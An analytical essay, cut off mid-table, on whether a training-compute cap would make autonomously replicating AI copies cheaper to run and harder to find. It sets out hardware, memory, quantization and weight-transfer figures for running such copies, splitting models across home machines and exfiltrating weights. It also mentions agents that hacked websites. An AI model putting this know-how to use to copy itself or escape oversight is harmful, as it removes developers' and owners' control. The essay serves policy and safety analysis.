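# Would a Training-Compute Cap Make Autonomous AI Copies Easier to Run and Harder to Find?

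## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A training-compute cap is a proposed legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to make any one AI model. Several groups of researchers want an international agreement built around such a cap, chiefly because they fear that people could lose control of AI systems. One way this might happen is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains hardware, installs its own weights there and keeps the new copy running without human help.

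A training-compute cap affects that danger only indirectly. It limits the compute used to train a model, while replication involves running copies of a model that already exists. The cap doesn't limit how many copies a compliant developer, or anyone else who has the model's weights, can run.

Another argument is that a cap, though meant to keep AI under control, would make this particular danger worse. Developers barred from training large models would focus on compact ones, and a runaway copy of a compact model would be cheaper to run and harder to find than a copy of a large one.

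### Training, inference and the cap

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the weights to predict the next token. It then adds a token to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots write their answers this way. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, also write this way, but some of their text consists of commands to a browser or an operating system.

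Training means finding good values for the weights. The developer starts with random values, runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Further training on narrower material, which developers call post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, without changing the weights.

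The number of operations in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A compute cap limits this product, but the developer can still choose how many weights and tokens to use within that limit.

The total compute used in a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The similar abbreviation FLOPS, or FLOP/s, stands for floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip or data centre can compute.

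### How high the cap would be

The strictest of the well-developed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement. The proposal defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, but improving a prompt does not because it changes no parameters.

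Other proposals set the limit higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which name a figure. Those four are the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

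| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The second row needs a caveat because Koopmanschap and Barten class 10^25 as a strict limit, while Al Ramiah and colleagues, in their discussion of thresholds, give it as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite. They describe it as an initial ceiling, and crossing it would bring closer scrutiny.

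The proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the NVIDIA datacenter chips used as a yardstick in this field, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same rate, they would take about two years to reach the lowest cap and about two thousand years to reach the highest. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. That is about four times the lowest cap, but only 1/250 of the highest.

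Miotti and colleagues would also ban hardware faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre would set the ban at 10^20, or about 100,000 H100s. They would require licences at lower speeds, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively. A single copy of a model running on a few chips would be far below even the licensing thresholds.

### Why the proposals limit training

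People who propose caps know that the harm comes from what a finished model does. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to set limits by capability, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. An inspector can count operations in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues also defend compute as an indirect but measurable proxy, and add that using it lets governments step in before a dangerous capability appears.

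This assumes that a model trained with few enough operations is safe to leave running. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophe through inference, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than their own framework contains. Their inspectors would check what large clusters are doing, including whether they are training models or only running them, but clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect than such a model is today, which is one reason they would restrict research too. The argument about replication concerns a model that is legal to train but able to spread, a case they leave to the more invasive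 measures.

Some proposals do include controls on running models. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips can decrypt and run them. Stolen weights would then be useless on an ordinary computer, however small the model. The technique needs an estimated one to five years of research, and it would not protect weights that a developer has already published. Model locking would be separate from a cap, and a government could adopt either without the other.

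### No cap appears to be in force

As of early December 2026, no country or group of countries appears to have adopted a training cap. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold in FLOP, but it places extra duties on developers who cross it and does not prohibit them from doing so.

An international cap would need the United States and China, and the American position is hostile. On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day later he announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed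 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes only one concrete element, human involvement in military AI decisions, which is unrelated to the size of training runs.

More proposals come from within the industry, but they mostly limit something other than training compute. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He named no level or date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean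 (2026) instead propose capping the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable, at 15% in their main estimate.

Neither a perplexity limit nor a limit on a company's research share would have quite the effect that the argument attributes to a training cap. The same perplexity limit would apply to a small model that predicts text as well as a large one, so a developer would gain nothing under that rule by building a smaller model. A limit on a company's research share would not apply to any single model.

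### Copies with their own weights, and agents that call a hosted model

Reports of AI systems "spreading" or "escaping" can refer to two quite different events.

In one form, which is autonomous replication in the strict sense, the system copies its own weights to another machine. It rents the machine with money it has earned or stolen, or breaks into it, then installs the software that runs the weights and starts a new copy that depends on nobody's permission. The developer cannot switch off this copy because the developer no longer controls the hardware it runs on, but the machine's owner can if they notice it.

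In the other case, only a program spreads. Most agents are small programs that send text to a model in a company's data centre and act on the reply. An agent could install itself on a thousand computers, but every copy would still depend on the same hosted model. The company could stop them all by finding and closing the account behind the traffic, though they could do a lot of damage before then. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, but hacking a website is different from copying the model's weights out of the company.

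Model size affects how easily a copy can spread only if the copy holds its own weights. A laptop can run an agent that calls the largest hosted model, because the provider's data centre supplies the memory and computing power. A copy that holds its own weights needs hardware that can supply both, and each additional billion parameters makes such hardware rarer and more expensive. The argument that smaller models replicate more easily therefore does not apply to agents that call a hosted model, which would be no easier to spread even if a cap halved the size of every hosted model.

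The categories can mix. An agent that calls a hosted model might download a different, openly published model and set it up on a rented server, which would create an independent AI system but not a copy of the agent. One self-contained copy can also serve many light agents at once, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of copies.

### The six premises

Spelled out, the case against a cap needs six claims, each of which could fail for its own reasons.

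1. A cap makes developers build smaller models. This is false if they respond by keeping the size and cutting the training data, or if the cap is too high to constrain them.
2. Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, keeps these models capable. This is false if a cap also leaves developers without strong enough models to learn from.
3. A model that small can still replicate by itself. This is false if obtaining hardware and keeping a copy alive take skills that only larger models have.
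4. Small models cost less to run. This is false if a small model needs so many more tokens or attempts for the same work that the saving disappears.
5. Copies on small hardware are harder to find. This is false if payments, network traffic or the copies' own behaviour expose them whatever machine they use.
6. The cap is what brings this about. This is false if developers would make equally capable small models without one.

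The conclusion is that a cap would make copies cheaper to run and harder to find. Premise 4 supports the first claim and premise 5 the second, so one of these premises could fail and leave the other claim intact. Both claims depend on premise 3, because a model that cannot replicate poses no problem of this kind, however cheap it is to run. Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook. If the same compact models would appear without a cap, the cap would not be the cause of the problem, even if every other premise were true.

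The height of the cap also affects premises 1 and 2 in opposite ways. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would give a developer working at the scale of DeepSeek-R1 no reason to build anything smaller. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would push developers to economise, but nobody could lawfully train a new model of DeepSeek-R1's class to serve as a teacher. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count a similar effect among the benefits of slowing American companies down, since the models available for Chinese developers to distill from would be less capable.

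However, even the strictest proposed cap would not remove the teacher models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, many of them with published weights, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using those. Developers could still use them as teachers, and anyone with enough hardware could still run them.

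## What hardware one copy needs

A machine can run a copy of a model if it has enough fast memory to hold both the weights and a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. The speed of that memory limits how quickly the copy produces text. Arithmetic, which a training cap limits, matters much less for running a single copy, so a home computer can sometimes run a model that only a data centre could have trained.

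### Memory for the weights

The space that weights take up follows from two numbers:

> gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, the model's weights take up 54 GB, more than any gaming card holds. At 4 bits they would take up 13.5 GB, but real files are somewhat larger because compressed formats also store scaling factors and keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Users on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, list 4-bit files at 15.7 to 17.9 GB. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that compresses open models, recommends 17 to 19 GB of total memory at 4 bits, 31 GB at 8 bits and 56 GB at 16 bits.

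### The key-value cache

To predict the next token, a language model compares the current token with the earlier ones. The parts of the network that do this are the attention layers. In each of them, every token has a key, a list of numbers that later tokens match themselves against, and a value, a list of numbers that they draw on when the match is good. Recalculating all the keys and values at every step would waste enormous effort, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. The cache works as the model's memory of the text so far, and its size grows with every token:

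> bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 counts both keys and values. Heads are separate comparisons that run in parallel within a layer, and head size is the length of each key or value. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses this formula with two bytes per number.

Alibaba's Qwen team lists 64 layers for its 27-billion-parameter model, 16 of which use full attention with four key-value heads of size 256. Each token therefore adds 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes to the key-value cache, assuming keys and values are stored at two bytes per number.

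Agents accumulate tokens fast because every file they open and every command's output is added to the text. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, an agent makes about 150 tool calls over 50 minutes on an average task, and the median session reaches 92,000 tokens. At that length, the cache of Qwen3.8-27B takes up 6 GB. At 262,144 tokens, the longest text the model natively supports, the cache takes up 17 GB, about as much as the 4-bit weights.

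Older designs needed far more cache. *PackKV* (2025) gives 50 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens in a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, whose weights take 14 GB. Qwen3.8-27B has about four times as many parameters but needs roughly an eighth as much cache per token. Much of the reduction comes from its other 48 layers, which use a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet. These layers keep a state of fixed size however long the text grows, as 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16* explains for the preceding version. This kind of change has done as much as smaller weights to make long agent sessions possible on a gaming card.

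### Speed for a single user

A copy that serves one user has to read all its weights from memory for every token it writes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the consequence: the chip uses each weight once per token, then waits for the next batch of weights to arrive, and its arithmetic units stand idle. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read per second, therefore sets an upper limit:

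> tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights read + bytes of cache read)

Kim ran Qwen3.8-27B, compressed to 3 bits per weight, on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that reads about 1,790 GB per second. The weights take 10.1 GB and the cache for a short text of 4,000 tokens takes about 0.3 GB, so the formula gives a limit of around 170 tokens per second. Kim measured 89. With 64,000 tokens of text, the larger cache lowers the limit to about 125, and Kim measured 71. Half the formula's limit is therefore a fair estimate for this model and card. Compression also speeds a model up by less than the formula predicts. Kim's 2-bit version is a third smaller than his 3-bit version but ran only 26% faster.

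The cache can be compressed too, but this reduces memory use more than it increases speed. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that cutting the cache of Llama-3-70B from 21 GB to 10.5 GB would raise its maximum speed on a B200, a datacenter chip, only from 49.7 to 53.2 tokens per second, because the chip still has to read the weights.

A copy that serves many sessions at once can use each read of the weights for all of them. Unsloth measured a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, apparently on one B200, at 134 tokens per second for a single session. With 64 sessions, the chip produced 4,407 tokens per second in total, or 69 per session. But each session needs its own cache, so memory limits how many a gaming card can run. On a 32 GB card, 17 GB of weights leave 15 GB, enough for two sessions of 92,000 tokens with full-precision caches. One copy can therefore run roughly one or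 two long-running agents on a gaming card and dozens on a datacenter chip.

### What quantization costs in quality

Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each uses fewer bits. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The simpler methods divide the weights into small groups and store a scale for each group. At 4 bits, they record each weight as the nearest of the 16 steps on that scale. If the steps are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. In Kim's method, which uses a more elaborate code, each additional bit cuts the average squared error about fourfold. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore adds little error, but the error rises steeply as the number of bits falls towards 2.

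Halving the precision to 8 bits lowers scores very little on nearly every test. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models from 2024 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on long answers. Two 8-bit methods lowered scores by an average of 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. Three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses grew with the length of the input. The effect also varied widely between models. The third 4-bit method lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points on a test of finding facts in long multilingual texts, while Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method.

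Newer models lose less on the usual scores when run at lower precision, but a final score can leave out some of the damage to an agent. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models simulated customer-service jobs that required many calls to software tools. They ran each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, 456 times per setting. No model's final score changed significantly at 4 bits, but the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that went to tools outside its permitted list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Its score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an attempt, and the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues recalculated success with only two failures allowed, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

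Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made this mistake at 16 bits and hardly more often at 4 bits. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization amplifies the errors a model already makes and adds almost no new kinds. For a copy running without supervision, the harm would depend on how many of its mistakes it could recover from, as it could from a failed software installation but not from a payment to the wrong address.

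Two other results support this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy but use tools differently and fail in different ways. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises tests by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit weights lowered performance by 1% to 3% on tool use but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

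Agents running on models compressed below 4 bits used to fail at long tasks even when short tests revealed no problems. One earlier 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Kim attributes such failures to developers tuning the compression mostly on short passages from the web. His method instead tunes it on recordings of the full-precision model working as an agent. It counts only errors on tokens the model wrote, excluding the tool outputs that fill much of a session, and gives more bits to the parts of the network where rounding does the most harm.

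On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the original model solved 44, Kim's 3-bit version 47, his 2.5-bit version 46 and his 2-bit version 33. The differences among the first three are within the margin of error. If these results hold up, a 27-billion-parameter agent at 2.5 bits fits in an 8.4 GB file with no measurable loss. With a 92,000-token cache it needs 14.4 GB, which just fits on a 16 GB card. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from the method's inventor, covers one model and includes only one attempt at each task. Four bits is the safer assumption for a copy that has to work reliably.

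### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest blocks of each layer with many smaller networks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. According to Vultr, a cloud company, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 512 experts, and each token uses ten selected by the router and one that all tokens share. The model has 125 billion parameters, but only 6 billion are active for each token.

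The speed formula counts only the active parameters because the chip reads no others for that token, but the memory formula counts all of them because the next token may go to different experts. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, uses vLLM's deployment recipe *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* as an example. The recipe is for a model with 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active. The model runs about as fast as a small dense model, but its weights alone need roughly 111 GB at 8 bits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also uses only some of its parameters for each token.

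At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, takes up about 17 GB of memory, and the machine reads all of it for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model, takes up around 100 GB, but the machine reads only about 3 GB per token. A mixture-of-experts model therefore suits a machine with a lot of fairly slow memory, while a dense model suits one with a small amount of fast memory.

### Three examples

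The smallest of the three examples is Qwen3.8-27B on one gaming card. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the workstation card that Kim used, so it should run the model at roughly the speeds he got. The 4-bit model with a 92,000-token session barely fits on a 24 GB card such as the older RTX 4090, which generates text more slowly because its memory is slower.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can run on a workstation when compressed. It has 125 billion main parameters and another 51 billion in a lookup table indexed by short sequences of tokens. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* lists the whole model at 355 GB in 16 bits and 90 GB in 3 bits, which just fits in the 96 GB of memory on an RTX PRO 6000. The compressed model's top choice for the next token matches the original's 88% of the time at 3 bits and 92% at 4 bits. Unsloth measured 100 tokens per second on the RTX PRO 6000, or 170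 with multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together.

The largest is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with 1.02 trillion parameters and 42 billion active. Xiaomi publishes it at 8 bits per weight, so the weights take 1,020 GB. *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a recipe for running it on the widely used serving program vLLM, calls for eight H200 chips with 141 GB each. Their combined 1,128 GB of memory leaves about 100 GB for the cache.

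| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | dense | mixture of experts | mixture of experts |
| Hardware | RTX 5090 gaming card, 32 GB | RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, 96 GB | server with eight H200s, 1,128 GB |
| Memory for weights | 10 GB at 3 bits, about 17 GB at 4 bits | 90 GB at 3 bits | 1,020 GB at 8 bits |
| Calculated speed limit, one user | 170 tokens/s at 3 bits | 600–800 tokens/s at 3–4 bits | 900 tokens/s |
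| Measured speed, one user | 89 tokens/s at 3 bits, on an RTX PRO 6000 | 100–170 tokens/s | no figure in the recipe |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 600 W | about 10 kW |
| Hardware price | $2,000 | about $8,500 | roughly $300,000–400,000 |

The power figures are manufacturers' ratings, and the prices are US prices from 2025. For the first two machines, the power and price figures cover only the card, not the rest of the computer. The server price is the least certain because sellers usually negotiate it.

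The speed limit is a poor guide to how fast the two mixture-of-experts models run. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next runs at between a sixth and an eighth of its limit. It has so few bytes to read per token that other delays, such as starting each small calculation, take up most of the time. If the server fell equally far short of its limit, it would write somewhat over 100 tokens per second, about as fast as the gaming card. So a bigger model needn't be slower on suitable hardware. But the server costs at least 150 times as much as the gaming card and draws several times the power that an ordinary household socket can supply.

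### Where consumer hardware ends

Analysts often use a cutoff of around 30 billion parameters. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, counts models below that size as "low-compute" because quantization increasingly lets them run on cheap hardware. Several kinds of machine make the cutoff less clear.

Apple's larger Macs and NVIDIA's DGX Spark are desktops whose processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. The DGX Spark went on sale in 2025 at about $4,000 with 128 GB, enough for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 4 bits. Its bandwidth is only 273 GB per second, which by the formula limits the dense Qwen3.8-27B to about 16 tokens per second at 4 bits and Flash-Next to about 90. According to *Running Qwen3.5 Locally*, by the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, a Mac with 256 GB can run a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters.

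Heavy compression can fit even larger models on a single machine, but it degrades them. Unsloth offers the 2.4-trillion-parameter member of the Qwen3.8 family at about 1.2 bits per weight, which shrinks it from 4.9 TB to 397 GB, small enough for a Mac with 512 GB of memory. In Unsloth's tests on other large models, going from about 1.6 bits to 1.2 raised perplexity from 2.6 to 4.5, a severe loss in the ability to predict text. The tests did not measure how much skill as an agent remains after compression. Dell's compatibility lists are more conservative. They include a desktop built around the DGX Spark's chip for Qwen's earlier 27-billion-parameter model, but only a datacenter server for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*.

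Ordinary computer memory, or RAM, is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a graphics card, but much slower. A common desktop with two channels of DDR4 memory reads about 58 GB per second. According to the formula, a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B can write at most 3.4 tokens per second on such a machine, which is consistent with a Hugging Face user's estimate of fewer than six. At that speed, an agent needs almost two and a half hours to write 30,000 tokens, compared with under six minutes at the speed Kim measured.

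A mixture-of-experts model would run faster. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could in theory reach 19 tokens per second from the same RAM, if the computer had enough of it. Unsloth suggests that running this model from RAM instead of graphics memory may make relatively little difference. That is hard to reconcile with a thirtyfold gap in bandwidth, though the gap in speed would be smaller in practice because the graphics card also falls well short of its theoretical limit.

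A computer can also split the model between RAM and the graphics card's memory. ai-suka's *Running Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on Limited VRAM with Selective MoE Offloading* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with its experts in 44 GB of RAM and only 1.5 GB on the graphics card. The blogger calls this slow but workable. Moving 12 layers onto the card used 18.5 GB of its memory and made the model much faster. Ordinary gaming computers can therefore run some models well above 30 billion parameters, if few of their parameters are active at a time and slow output is acceptable. Reading long documents is also slow, because the chip processes many input tokens at once and is limited by its arithmetic speed.

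Old datacenter chips can sell at consumer prices. Puri notes that ten NVIDIA V100s, a model from 2017, cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. Together they have 160 or 320 GB of memory, depending on the version.

### One model split across home machines

Several home computers could together run a model too large for any one of them, with each holding a few of its layers. The first would run its layers and send the result to the second, and so on until the last produced a token. The process would then repeat for the next token.

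Computers that share a model need to send each other little data per token. Qwen3.8-27B passes 5,120 numbers from layer to layer, or about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits, which a 100 Mbit/s connection carries in less than a millisecond. The connection's delay is a bigger problem. If each transfer over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, four computers need at least 0.2 seconds per token, so they can't exceed five tokens per second however fast their graphics cards are. MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes up 510 GB at 4 bits, so with 24 GB of weights on each machine it would need 22 computers and more than a second per token.

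Measured speeds fall in the same range. Petals, a system that Borzunov and colleagues released in 2022 for running models across volunteers' computers, generated about one token per second from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on consumer graphics cards. The project later reported up to six tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Those results are several years old, but better chips don't shorten the network delay between homes.

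Such a network can work on several tasks at once, with each computer handling a different task, so its total output can be much higher than its speed on any single task. It also breaks easily, because when one computer switches off, another has to download its layers before work resumes. Long inputs add to the traffic. A 92,000-token session on Qwen3.8-27B sends nearly a gigabyte across each connection when the model first reads it, which takes over a minute at 100 Mbit/s. Splitting a trillion-parameter model across homes is possible in principle, but the copy would depend on dozens of machines staying online and would write too slowly for most long agent tasks.

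### How long the weights take to copy

Before a new copy can run, its weights have to reach the new machine. A gigabyte is 8 gigabits, so the shortest transfer time in seconds is the file size in gigabytes times 8, divided by the connection speed in gigabits per second. The table compares 16 GB, about the size of Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, with 600 GB, about the size of a trillion-parameter model at just under 5 bits.

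| Connection | 16 GB | 600 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbit/s, a slow home upload | 1 hour 47 minutes | 2.8 days |
| 100 Mbit/s, ordinary home broadband | 21 minutes | 13 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s, fast home fibre | 2 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s, a well-connected server | 13 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s, a datacenter link | 1.3 seconds | 48 seconds |

On the fastest links, the disks would probably be slower than the network, so real transfers would take longer. Even so, file size is not a major obstacle to copying between data centres. It matters most for a copy on a home computer, because many home connections upload far more slowly than they download. If the weights are already public, the new machine can download them from a site such as Hugging Face, so the old machine's upload speed doesn't matter.

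Secret weights have to be copied from a machine that already holds them, so their size can help protect them. A developer could limit all outgoing traffic from the computers that store its weights to, say, 10 Mbit/s. At that speed, copying 600 GB would take five and a half days of continuous transfer, while 16 GB would take about three and a half hours. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 8.4 GB by Kim's method would take less than two hours.

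## Whether a training cap makes models smaller

Under a training cap, developers can use their compute to train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Premise 1, that a cap makes developers build smaller models, depends on which they would choose.

### The formula for training compute

When a model predicts a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. During training, working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per weight for every token:

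> training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Inference involves only the prediction, so it takes about two operations per active parameter per token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also counts only the active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

### The compute-optimal size at each cap

For a fixed amount of training compute, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for it by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes at each. At every budget, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell as the models grew and then rose, because the largest models were trained on too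 little text.

The minima showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

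Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. Substituting it into the formula gives the compute-optimal size for any cap:

> cap = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²
>
> parameters = √(cap ÷ 120)

| Cap | Compute-optimal dense model | Training tokens | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion parameters | 1.8 trillion | 46 GB | two 32 GB gaming cards or one workstation card |
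| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion parameters | 5.8 trillion | 144 GB | two 96 GB workstation cards or a few datacenter chips |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion parameters | 58 trillion | 1.4 TB | more than one server with eight H200s |

The level of the cap decides which class of hardware a compute-optimal model needs. Model size grows only with the square root of compute, so a cap a thousand times higher allows a model about 32 times larger. Before Hoffmann and colleagues, the standard estimate was that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger. By that estimate, the higher cap would allow a model about 170 times larger.

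A developer spending 10^26 FLOP on a compute-optimal dense model would give it about 910 billion parameters. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the model would have a tenth as many. Premise 1 therefore holds in its simplest form, but even the smaller model is too big for a single gaming card.

Later checks have confirmed the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated it in three ways, and the third, which fits one formula to all the results, implied about 70. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and traced the discrepancy to fitting software that had stopped too early and to rounding in the published numbers. Its own fit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous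 by up to 15.2%, but repeating the fit with three interpretations of the counts gave about 20 each time.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better text lowers the ratio, which means a larger model for the same compute. Under a 10^24 cap, the compute-optimal model would have 129 billion parameters at 10 tokens per parameter and 65 billion at 40. Neither model would fit on an ordinary gaming card.

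The figures for higher caps are less certain. Training Chinchilla took more than half of 10^24 FLOP, so the lowest cap is close to a run that Hoffmann and colleagues carried out. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 1,700 times as much compute, and the same researchers saw signs that their method overestimates the best size for very large models.

### Overtraining

A compute-optimal model gives the best quality for its training compute, but it isn't the cheapest to run. Each token it processes or generates takes a number of operations proportional to the model's size. A developer who expects many users can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining.

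Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* when training a smaller model for longer reduces the total compute for training and use. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process two trillion tokens for users. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer reaches the same quality with 17% less total compute.

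Meta went much further with its Llama 3 models, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For the version with 8 billion parameters, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion and 70-billion versions were both still improving steadily after 15 trillion tokens, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). By the formula, training the smaller one took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which every proposed cap would allow. Training the larger one took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the strictest cap.

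A developer who spent the whole of 10^24 FLOP on an 8-billion-parameter model could train it on about 21 trillion tokens. Its weights would take up 4 GB at 4 bits, little enough for almost any gaming card. But it would be a considerably worse model than the same compute could have produced. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit allows a rough estimate of how much worse:

> loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ parameters^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ tokens^0.3658

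The first term is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training set grows. The table applies the fit to four dense models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. Its last column gives the compute a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Weights at 4 bits | Compute-optimal run with the same loss |
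|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.6 trillion | 2 | 140 GB | 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 46 GB | 10^24 FLOP |
| 27 billion | 6.2 trillion | 230 | 13.5 GB | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
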